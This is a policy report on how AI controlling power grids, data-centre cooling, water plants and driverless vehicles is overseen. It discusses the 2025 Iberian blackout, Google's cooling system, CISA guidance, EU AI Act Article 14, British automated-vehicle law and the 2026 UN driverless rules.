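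If a city buys its devices from several suppliers, one supplier's mistake cannot reach every device. Suppose each supplier has a 1% chance per year of sending an update that disables all its devices. A city that uses one supplier has a 1% chance per year of losing every device. If it splits its devices equally between two suppliers that fail independently, it has about a 2% chance of losing half of them and a 0.01% chance of losing them all. The expected loss is the same, but losing every device is 100 times less likely.

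But the city then has to test two products, train staff on both and fix security flaws in both, and it may lose a bulk discount. It also has to check that the suppliers are independent, because two brands of heat pump may rely on the same cloud service or language model. In that case, the city would take on the extra work and expense without getting the diversity it wanted.

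## How is AI overseen in power, water and industrial plants?

A faulty update does less harm when other equipment stands between the software and the machinery. Power stations, waterworks and factories relied on this arrangement long before they installed AI. They use several layers of control, and the last one can shut equipment down without human approval.

### Four layers of control

Take a pumping station that supplies a town. The pressures below are made up, but the arrangement is typical.

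| Layer | In the pumping station | What AI does at this layer in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Picks a target pressure every hour, based on demand and electricity prices | Recommends settings and maintenance, and in some buildings and data centres changes the settings itself |
| Ordinary control | Adjusts the pump's speed continuously to hold the target, here 5 bar | Small trained models in some controllers balance loads or detect anomalies |
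| Operator alarms | Alerts a person at 6 bar | Models look for early signs of failing equipment and warn the operator |
| Protective equipment | Cuts power to the pump at 7 bar | Usually nothing, since this layer follows fixed rules and has its own sensors |

The last column mostly follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with eight other US and foreign agencies. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA places predictive models close to the machinery and language models mainly in the business offices, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

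Protective equipment is a simple form of runtime assurance. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a 2024 technical report from the standards body ISO on using non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. Suppose the optimiser wrongly sets the target pressure to 9 bar, and the ordinary controller speeds up the pump to reach it. An operator gets an alarm at 6 bar and may have a minute or two to react. At 7 bar the protective switch cuts the power, whatever the operator has done. This protects the pipes, but the town loses pressure until somebody restarts the pump.

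Oversight also depends on whether the AI's output goes to a person or straight to the controller. When a model recommends a pressure of 4.6 bar and an operator enters it, the operator is in the loop. If the model changes the target itself, the operator is at best on the loop, able to monitor the change and intervene. In practice, automation bias can make the difference small, because operators may accept recommendations without checking them.

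Some plants are moving from using AI for advice to giving it direct control. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that factories, grids and data centres are bringing AI into the control loop, and that some operators of battery, solar and wind farms are exploring AI agents. Lee is describing early adopters, and runs Dragos, a company that sells security monitoring to such plants. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* lists uses among American operators, from analytics dashboards to real-time load management and, recently, tools in which several AI agents support a decision.

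### Ninety seconds in Spain

On 28 April 2025, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators investigated the collapse, and ENTSO-E, the grid operators' association, published the results in its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). The blackout was the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

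Grid operators control voltage partly through reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the lines without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, so a plant that halved its output also halved its absorption, even if the voltage was already rising.

The timeline combines the panel's slides with the fuller account in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

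| Time | Event | Seconds until the last link to France failed |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points as large renewable plants reduce their output | 84 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 megawatts of generation | 27 |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with the loss of another 727 megawatts | 8 |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several regions start to disconnect, with the loss of 928 megawatts | 7 |
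| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | 5 |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | 3 |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France fails | 0 |

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss pushed the voltage higher and made the next plant disconnect. The plants disconnected to protect themselves, as trading firms did when their programs stopped buying in May 2010. Some disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Even the rules left little margin, because Spain let its main grid reach 435 kilovolts in some conditions and required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age.

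In the half hour before the collapse, operators in Spain and France damped two episodes in which power and voltage swung back and forth. The measures they used also raised the voltage. The voltage had at times been low during those episodes, so operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, the large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and the operators, who switched the coils by hand, could not connect the rest in time. After the Granada transformer failed, they had 19 seconds before the next large loss.

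According to pv magazine, the operators also could not monitor in real time the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and the amount that generators supplied. Bialek (2026), a professor who has analysed the blackout, adds that some automatic voltage equipment is designed to react slowly to avoid needless switching.

The emergency defences were fast enough and worked as designed, but they protect against a different danger, falling frequency, and could not stop the collapse. When the frequency falls, they disconnect customers. This reduces the load on the lines, and lightly loaded lines tend to have higher voltage.

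The panel did not identify AI as a cause of the blackout. Missing fault logs kept the panel from finding out why some generators disconnected, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. But fixed settings, weak voltage control and manual switching explain the collapse well enough without AI. The panel recommended that grid operators switch the reactors automatically. An ordinary controller could do this by connecting a coil at a set voltage.

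### AI that runs the cooling

Cooling a data centre leaves far more time for mistakes, and it is one of the best-documented cases of AI controlling industrial equipment directly. In 2016 Google introduced a model that advised its operators on how to run the cooling. The operators learned from the advice but found that carrying it out took too much effort and supervision, according to Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Google then let the software apply the settings itself. The 2018 system worked like this:

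1. Every five minutes, software in the cloud received readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discarded settings whose effects it could not predict confidently, and any that broke limits the operators had set.
4. It sent the best remaining settings to the data centre, where a local control system checked them against its own limits before applying them.

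Operators could end AI control at any time, and the site's older rules then took over. The system also switched to a neutral state automatically if it broke a safety limit. Google confined the AI to a narrow range of operation, giving up some savings for safety. At launch, efficiency was about 12% better than its historical level, and nine months later it was about 30% better.

Comparing a system's performance with past performance is a weak test because other things may also have changed. Critics said Google's earlier claim that its 2016 model had cut cooling energy by 40% lacked peer review and was hard to reproduce, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).

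*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a fairer test of a successor system. DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane ran experiments at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI and Trane's existing controller alternated days so that both ran in similar weather. The cooling systems used about 9% less energy under the AI at one site and 13% less at the other.

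Every five minutes, the software considered 100,000 combinations of settings. Several neural networks predicted what each combination would do, and the software treated disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. For a quantity with an upper limit, such as a water temperature, a combination passed only if

average prediction + α × standard deviation of the predictions ≤ limit

where α sets how cautious the software is. Suppose the limit is 8°C, the predictions average 7.6°C and their standard deviation is 0.3°C. With α = 1 the result is 7.9°C and the combination passes. With α = 2 it is 8.2°C, and the software rejects it.

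The software can guarantee limits on its own settings because it chooses them. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that limits on the results hold only if the predictions are right. The building's own control system therefore checks each command and can change it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the old controller takes over if no combination of settings passes, and that the evidence comes from two experiments rather than a broad rollout.

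Zhan (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reports savings of 14% to 21% in a working data centre, with no violation of safety or operating limits in 2,000 hours of experiments. This is encouraging, but 2,000 hours is less than three months. If violations happen independently, a system that averages one a month could still run that long without any.

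Direct control remains less common than these results might suggest. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes learned control in full-scale data centres as at an early stage, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployment lags behind the algorithms. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that the savings companies report are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site could achieve.

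Operators can introduce such a system in stages. *LC-Opt* (2025) proposes starting in a "shadow mode", in which the AI calculates settings from live data and operators compare them with the existing controller's settings without applying them. The AI would then get supervised control of a non-critical part of the plant. Shadow mode costs little and does not put the plant at risk, but it cannot show how the plant would have responded to the AI's settings.

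All this checking is possible because cooling is slow. The AI works in five-minute steps, whereas the Iberian grid collapse took less than 100 seconds from the first rise in voltage to the last broken link.

### What CISA and its partners advise

The December 2025 guidance gives its firmest warning about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They can invent plausible but false information, and an operator who believed it might run equipment in an unsafe state. CISA also notes that developers usually build some randomness into the output, so the same question can get different answers.

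This still lets a language model summarise maintenance records. The boundary is harder to draw when an operator asks the model why the pressure is rising and acts on the reply. The operator has formally made the safety decision, but has based it on information from the model. CISA advises training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage readings or their own senses, and this advice matters most in cases like this.

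The agencies write that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning physical safety that depends on equipment working correctly. They want owners to decide in advance who does what, keep an inventory of AI components, and log the AI's actions under a separate identity so that investigators can tell them from a person's. They also say contracts should let owners switch off AI features that suppliers have built into their equipment.

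Each process that uses AI should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and the owner should decide beforehand how bad the AI's output has to get before that happens. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data to the AI but the AI has no permanent connection back to the plant. This design suits a model that predicts when a generator will need repair, but it rules out the kind of cloud control that Google used in 2018.

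CISA also advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and warns that problems with active systems can escalate before operators notice them. Human approval is a good protection when the process can wait, but in Spain waiting for a person was part of the problem. In March 2026 the European panel therefore recommended more automation in voltage control. The two sets of advice, both voluntary, are compatible if conventional automation with fixed rules handles decisions that must be made within seconds and people approve the slower decisions that an AI proposes.

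### Is adoption outrunning the safeguards?

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can protect it against the risks. They say that as AI gradually replaces human labour, fewer people remain who could step in or return to the old method. Companies also build more of their operations around the AI, so a fix that is affordable now may later become too expensive or impractical. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyberattacks since.

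AI seems to be widely used for monitoring and advice in power, water and industrial plants. Suppliers now sell equipment with AI built in, so an owner without an inventory may not know how much AI the plant contains, and surveys may undercount adoption as a result. AI that operates equipment by itself is still at an early stage, even in large data centres, whose owners have more expertise in AI than almost any water company.

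The protective layer stops the pump at 7 bar, whoever chose the pressure. This protects against a single fault that the designers foresaw, which is a good reason to keep AI out of that layer. But the layer works only if its settings are correct, and in Spain many protective settings did not match the rules or the grid's needs. The blackout also spread through protective disconnections, most of which made sense for the individual plant. AI could make such cascades more likely if it saves money by running many plants closer to their limits at the same time.

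Protective equipment also doesn't show what went wrong. Lee writes that too many companies already cannot reconstruct an industrial failure because they never collected the data, and expects AI to make this worse. The missing fault logs in Spain suggest the concern is realistic, even for equipment without AI.

The claim that remedies become more expensive with time is plausible but depends on what needs fixing. Rooftop solar is a good example from outside AI. Spain's grid operators could neither see nor control most small systems, and some of these disconnected as the voltage rose, which made the collapse worse. The panel wants small systems to stay connected through brief periods of high voltage. That requirement is easy to set before anyone buys the equipment, but changing installed equipment could mean visiting every house. According to Power Magazine, the panel also found the causes remarkably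 similar to those of a 2024 grid failure in south-east Europe, so there had been some warning a year earlier.

Software is easier to replace than hardware, and a company that waits can learn from other companies' mistakes. Rules written too early may also be designed for a technology that is obsolete five years later. Delay does the most harm where AI has changed things that a software update cannot restore, such as the wiring of a plant or the number of people who know how to run it.

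### Can people still take over?

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that operators lose the skills they no longer use, and CISA now warns that heavy reliance on AI can have the same effect. Lee adds that plants should keep those skills in case the AI market collapses and a supplier suddenly disappears, because they would then have to run by hand or on their older systems.

Google's cooling system fell back on fixed rules, which need no human skill at the moment of failure. But someone has to update the rules as equipment wears out or changes, and after a few years of uninterrupted AI control, nobody may know whether they still work. The experiments with Trane happened to avoid this problem because the old controller ran every other day. A plant could run its old controller less often and keep more of the savings. If the AI saves 13% and the old controller runs one day in ten, the average saving is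 still 11.7%.

On a power grid, manual control matters mainly after a collapse, when people have to restart the system. In a "black start", operators use generators that can start without outside power to supply small areas, then join those areas together. After a blackout in Spain, several black starts failed, including in Galicia and Andalucía, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas instead. The main grid was not fully back until about 4 a.m. the next day.

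The panel found difficulties in starting the generators, unstable local grids and failed telephone systems. These problems suggest that a fallback can fail when a country almost never uses it, but they are mostly problems with equipment and don't prove that the staff had lost their skills. The panel recommended realistic black-start tests and joint training at least every three years. It also recommended that grid operators and key power plants have telephones that work for at least 24 hours in a blackout.

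Three years between exercises may be too long because of staff turnover. If 15% of a control room's staff leave each year and are replaced, about 39% of operators (1 − 0.85³) will never have taken part in an exercise at the plant just before the next one. Regular simulator sessions, which Bainbridge suggested for plant operators, would help.

Practice also cannot make up for staff cuts. Suppose a waterworks cuts its night shift from five people to one because the AI runs its twenty pumping stations without trouble. The remaining person may be able to run any one station by hand, but if the AI fails at all twenty, most of the stations will have to rely on conventional automation or stay off until more staff arrive.

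## What human oversight does the law require?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk, but it doesn't specify whether one person may supervise twenty pumping stations. Lawmakers have postponed this requirement until December 2027 at the earliest. They regulate cars and most other moving machines under other laws.

### What Article 14 says

Article 14 of the Act, in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider and the deployer. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The deployer, the organisation using the system, must assign oversight to people with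 the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A grid operator that builds its own controller could be both provider and deployer.

The system must enable the people assigned to oversee it to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
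- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state"

These abilities are required only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

Article 14 sets no response time and no limit on how many systems one person may oversee. Its only numerical requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

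Article 14 doesn't set a single response time, which would make little sense for systems as different as grids and buildings. But it also doesn't explicitly require the provider to work out how much time an overseer will have, or to show that a person can act within that time.

### Which infrastructure systems count?

AI in infrastructure is high-risk only if it meets three conditions, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), which summarises the Commission's draft guidelines. The provider must intend the AI as a safety component. The AI must help run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. And the organisation using it must be a "critical entity", a status governments give to essential operators under a separate EU directive.

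The third condition leaves a gap. A company that controls 100,000 home heat pumps could disrupt a local grid, but its software would fall outside this category unless a government had designated the company.

In July 2026, lawmakers rewrote the definition of a safety component in an amending law reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or optimisation doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

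In the draft guidelines' examples, an AI system that adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic is high-risk, and so is an AI pressure sensor in a water network. Software that forecasts electricity demand is not high-risk, provided that separate systems handle the core safety functions. A tool that predicts when a gas pipeline will need maintenance is also not high-risk if the pipeline's existing safety systems still work independently.

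Under this approach, the pumping station's optimiser would probably fall outside the rules as long as a conventional switch cuts the power at 7 bar. If the owner removed the switch and relied on the optimiser to keep the pressure safe, the optimiser would probably become a safety component. Companies therefore have a good reason to keep conventional safeguards, which spare them the cost of complying.

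Some of the European Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. It excludes robots that patrol heating plants because they can only detect problems, not intervene. But it includes software that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load or shutdowns, even though that software also leaves intervention to someone else.

The electricity industry had lobbied for a narrow definition, with Eurelectric (2025) asking the Commission in an earlier consultation to exclude "supportive or peripheral algorithms". The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission was aiming to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

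### When the rules start

The July 2026 amendment replaced the original deadlines with two later ones, one for AI with a listed use, such as running a power grid, and one for AI in a regulated product, such as a lift.

| System | Where its oversight rules come from | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety component in infrastructure run by a critical entity | Article 14 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety component in a product such as a lift or gas appliance, if the product needs an outside safety assessment | Article 14, which the Commission may limit where product law protects people equally well | 2 August 2028 |
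| Autonomous mobile machine | The Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027, with further AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
| Car | Vehicle approval law | The AI Act sets no date |

Many household devices will fall outside these categories. For example, a smart thermostat might need a third-party assessment because of its radio, but under the amendment, an assessment required only for radio interference does not make a product's AI high-risk.

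Systems already on the market are also exempt. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a grid controller in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model for years without complying with Article 14, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption spares companies from redesigning equipment that already works, but it also rewards them for releasing a product just before the deadline. Since infrastructure equipment often lasts for decades, controllers without the required oversight features could still be running in the 2040s.

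### Cars and mobile machines

Article 14 does not apply directly to robotaxis. Cars, aircraft and trains have their own approval laws, and the AI Act only requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. For cars, the UN's rules on automated driving also apply. Article 14 may therefore cover the traffic lights at a junction but not the driverless cars that stop at them.

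The July 2026 amendment moved machinery into the same group. The EU's Machinery Regulation still applies from 20 January 2027, but the amendment requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to it. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect those in the AI Act, including human oversight.

Until then, the Machinery Regulation's existing rules on autonomous mobile machines apply. They cover machines such as warehouse robots and driverless farm equipment, but not ordinary road vehicles. A machine must work in an enclosed, protected area, be able to detect people, animals and obstacles nearby, or both. If its control system learns or changes its own behaviour, the machine must still keep to its defined task and area.

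The regulation describes the supervisor's job much more precisely than Article 14 does. The supervisor watches the machine from a distance, though not necessarily all the time. The machine must send the supervisor a complete and accurate picture of its movements, and must alert them when a dangerous situation needs intervention. The supervisor may stop or restart the machine, or move it to a safe position, but only while they can see the area directly or on a screen. A machine that needs this supervisory function must not be able to operate without it.

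These rules suit a warehouse well. If somebody steps in front of a robot, the robot's own sensors have to deal with it, because a supervisor who checks in only occasionally could not. The supervisor handles slower problems, such as a robot stuck behind a fallen pallet. But the regulation doesn't limit the number of robots per supervisor or set a deadline for answering an alert, so a warehouse could end up with the same kind of queue that Waymo's cars faced in San Francisco.

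### Britain makes companies responsible

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. Uber's test car in Tempe would not have qualified as autonomous, because its safety depended on an operator watching the road.

Each approved vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives itself. The government's safety principles must aim for these cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

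Some cars will still need somebody on board who can take over. While the car drives itself, this "user-in-charge" cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car signals that the person must take over, it must give them enough time to prepare and do so. Once that time has passed, the person is responsible for the driving again.

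A robotaxi with no user-in-charge needs a licensed operator, which has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. If a British city had a blackout like San Francisco's, a slow reply from remote staff would be dealt with under the operator's licence. The Act doesn't set staffing levels, but the government can set requirements through licensing regulations. Regulators will be able to fine companies or suspend an authorisation, and a company that hides safety information can be prosecuted.

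The main difference is that the EU's Article 14 requires a system that a person can oversee, whereas Britain requires a car that drives safely without immediate supervision and a company that is responsible for it. Britain's approach fits fast systems better because it doesn't rely on anyone's reactions, but regulators must be able to judge whether a car is safe enough. It also covers only road vehicles.

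Most of the British scheme has yet to be implemented. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, and to allow small commercial pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026. In December 2025 it began collecting evidence for the detailed regulations.

### A stop button on a 20-millisecond controller

Suppose a national grid operator in Europe buys an AI controller that measures the grid's frequency and sends a new command to a group of batteries every 20 milliseconds. An engineer in the control room has a stop button. The operator is a critical entity, and the controller reached the market in 2028, so the exemption for older models does not apply.

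The controller is probably high-risk, since its purpose is to prevent dangerous disturbances. However, a recital in the original Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but "are not necessary in order for the system to function", so a controller that the grid cannot run without might not qualify.

If it is high-risk, the operator can meet each of Article 14's demands, but few of them help against a single bad command.

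| What the engineer must be able to do | How the operator could provide it | Does it stop a bad command in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the controller | Training, live displays and alarms | No |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Exercises with deliberate errors | No |
| Interpret its output | A log that explains each group of commands | No, but it helps afterwards |
| Decide not to use it, or override it | Rules for switching it off before a storm, and manual control of the batteries | Only if the engineer acts beforehand |
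| Stop it safely | A button that hands over to a conventional controller | No, but it prevents later commands |

Drivers needed 0.87 seconds to brake at an obvious stop sign, which is enough time for 43 commands. An engineer who needs 30 seconds to understand the problem would press the button after 1,500 commands.

There is a good case that this arrangement is still legal. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, but it does not require them to approve or catch every command. It expressly allows oversight measures built into the system and requires that measures match the system's level of autonomy. Where lawmakers wanted people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, as with biometric identification, they wrote that requirement into the article. Sharma and Pursiainen also note that the Act's oversight measures can include built-in constraints that the system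 cannot override.

Spain's AI supervision agency similarly writes in its non-binding guide to Article 14 that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable (AESIA, 2025). The less oversight a person can exercise, the stricter the agency wants the checks and governance to be. It also suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately makes mistakes to test whether its overseers notice. A grid operator would have to run this test in a simulator rather than on the live grid.

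The objection is that the engineer oversees the controller in name only. Article 14 requires that the system can be "effectively overseen", and a person who always acts too late has little effect. The button may even do harm if a regulator decides that the controller needs fewer safeguards because of it, or if people later blame the engineer for not pressing it. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

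The strength of this objection depends on whether a single command can cause serious harm. If it can, the button is useless against that danger, and only automatic protection will help. If the harm builds up over many commands, the operator can make the button useful by limiting how fast it builds up.

Suppose each command can raise the batteries' output by up to 2 megawatts. In 30 seconds of bad commands, the controller could order an increase of 3,000 megawatts, if the batteries were large enough. A separate device could cap the total change at 50 megawatts until the engineer approves more. A large national grid can normally absorb an error of that size, so the engineer would have time to investigate and press the button. But the cap would also prevent the controller from responding fully to a real emergency that needs 500 megawatts. The operator would need other reserves for that, or a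 higher cap that leaves the engineer less time.

The first reading fits the wording of Article 14 better, but the word "effectively" should still impose some requirement. A sensible test would be whether the built-in limits keep the damage tolerable until the engineer has had time to act. The capped controller would pass and the uncapped one would fail, although both have the same button. The button also has to leave the grid in a safe state, so switching the controller off would not be enough if nothing else were balancing the grid.

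### The missing standards

European standards are supposed to turn Article 14's general wording into technical requirements. Companies don't have to follow them, but once the EU formally recognises a standard, regulators presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The relevant draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It was still under development in December 2025, according to AESIA's guide.

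Lawmakers gave the delay in writing standards as one of their main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission for more openness in how standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters because a technical committee may decide what "effectively overseen" means in practice, which is partly a political question.

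A useful oversight standard could require providers to state how quickly harm can develop, how long a trained person needs to respond, and what protects people in the meantime. It wouldn't need to set one response time for every system. It could also require deployers to test how many systems one person can handle when several fail at once. Such a standard could build on a 2024 ISO specification on controllability that Sharma and Pursiainen point to, which covers how people observe an AI system, how control passes to them, and how to verify that this works.

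The standard will also matter for machinery, because until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that their high-risk systems comply. A company planning to sell a grid controller or a warehouse robot in 2028 is probably designing it already, and may have to decide before the standard is finished how much time to give its human overseers.

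## Can regulators keep up with systems that change after approval?

A standard for human oversight can go out of date soon after experts finish it, because the systems it covers keep changing. A regulator that approves a driverless car judges one version of its software, on certain roads, in a fleet of a certain size. Waymo's fleet grew from 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 to 4,488 by November, and the company updates their software during the year. The roads also change as cities close lanes and dig up streets.

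A growing fleet encounters rare faults more often, even if its software stays the same. Waymo's fleet drove 4 million miles a week in February, so it would encounter a fault that appears once in 10 million miles about every two and a half weeks. If Waymo reaches 20,000 vehicles and each drives as far as before, the fleet would encounter that fault nearly three times a week. A company would need about 30 million miles of test driving to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once before approval, and a major update could make much of that evidence obsolete.

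### Tests, safety cases and audits

Traditional car rules rely on fixed tests, such as whether a car can stop from a given speed within a given distance. Any competent laboratory should get the same result, and a car's brakes rarely change after the sale. But driving software changes after the sale, and a company can tune it to pass a known test.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Part of one for a robotaxi might look like this:

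- **Claim:** the car will not drive in a closed freeway lane.
- **Argument:** it detects cones and signs, and leaves the freeway if it cannot work out which lanes are open.
- **Evidence:** results from simulations, a test track and supervised drives.
- **Assumption:** road crews mark closures much as they did in the tests.

The assumption is the part of a safety case most likely to fail. If crews in a new city place their cones differently, the argument no longer holds, even though the software has not changed. Somebody has to notice this and revise the case, so regulators combine safety cases with two other methods. A safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to find hazards, approve changes and assign responsibility, and auditors check whether staff follow them. In-service monitoring means collecting and reporting safety data once the cars are in use.

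| Method | What the regulator examines | What happens when the software or the roads change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | A car's performance in a defined situation | The result may describe a car that no longer exists |
| Safety case | The company's reasoning and evidence | An assumption may fail, and the company has to revise the case |
| Audited safety management system | The company's procedures | The procedures still apply, but good procedures can produce a bad update |
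| In-service monitoring | What the cars do on public roads | The data can reveal a problem, but only after the public has been exposed to it |

Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, supports the combination because safety claims have to stay valid as software and operating areas change. But it warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless someone independent assesses them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, also supports safety cases but objects to detailed rules about how companies manage safety, arguing that such rules depend on the judgement of the people involved and don't establish a minimum level of safety. That is true, but it is also a reason to want an outside reviewer. The Alliance would rather let companies use reviewers from a separate part of their own organisation.

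Monitoring also needs a reference level to compare the cars with. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) proposes that monitoring should give an early indication when a car stops behaving as its pre-approval assessment predicted. The paper describes one way to set the reference level, which is to have expert assessors ride with human drivers and rate them, but adds that covering Europe's many situations and driving cultures would take far more of this work.

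### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It adopted two legal instruments with similar content because its members belong to different treaties.

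| | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| How it works | An authority approves a type of vehicle, and other countries applying the regulation recognise the approval | Each country decides through its own procedures how much to put into national law |
| Position in early December 2026 | Not yet in force | Established, but with no automatic effect on national law |

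UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but Regulation 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) sent governments the formal notice on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months.

Before approval, a manufacturer must pass an audit of its safety management system, submit a safety case, and show that its simulations, track tests and road tests are credible. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely more on these requirements and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

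The rules require the car to drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that nobody can yet measure this. Consumer Reports, which usually wants stricter rules than the industry does, likewise asked the US government to clarify how it would measure equivalence. Under the rules, the car's driving also "shall not cause" collisions. The Alliance considers this unachievable because sensors get blocked and other people behave unpredictably.

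After approval, manufacturers must promptly notify the authorities of critical occurrences, follow up with short-term reports on critical and significant ones, and periodically report broader trends. Some of the reporting thresholds are contentious. The Alliance points out that an injury requiring "medical attention" could include one that sends someone to a pharmacy for a bandage. It also doubts that a tow reliably indicates a serious crash, since minor sensor damage can leave an automated car undrivable.

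Each vehicle must carry a recorder for safety-related data about its automated driving. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, explains that the recorder must resist tampering and deliver its data in a standard format, and that the manufacturer must provide the information needed to interpret the data. Investigators of the Spanish blackout were not guaranteed comparable data.

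The rules for updates are less settled. The manufacturer's safety management system covers the vehicle's whole life, so the company has to manage each change under audited procedures. But "system updates and thresholds" was still on the drafting group's list of matters to work on in May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulations. The Alliance wants companies to be able to make incremental changes to a car's operational design domain without full recertification. This is sensible for one extra street, but a company could add a whole city through a series of small changes and never go through full recertification.

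Regulators have a harder time keeping up with changes to cars that use a single AI model for the entire driving task. When engineers retrain such a model to handle roadworks better, they may also change how it treats cyclists, and they cannot point to a single component that they altered. Japan has collected views on these systems from governments and companies. GlobalAutoRegs reports a common view that Regulation 185 generally works for these systems and that they need no special category, although explaining their failures is important.

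### What national authorities still have to do

Regulation 185 requires authorities to have enough expertise to audit a manufacturer and challenge its safety case. At a session in January, Switzerland asked whether this requirement applies to countries that only accept approvals from elsewhere. Britain's representative answered that it applies only to the authority granting the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A small country can therefore admit driverless cars without being able to assess them, which saves money but makes it dependent on another country's regulator.

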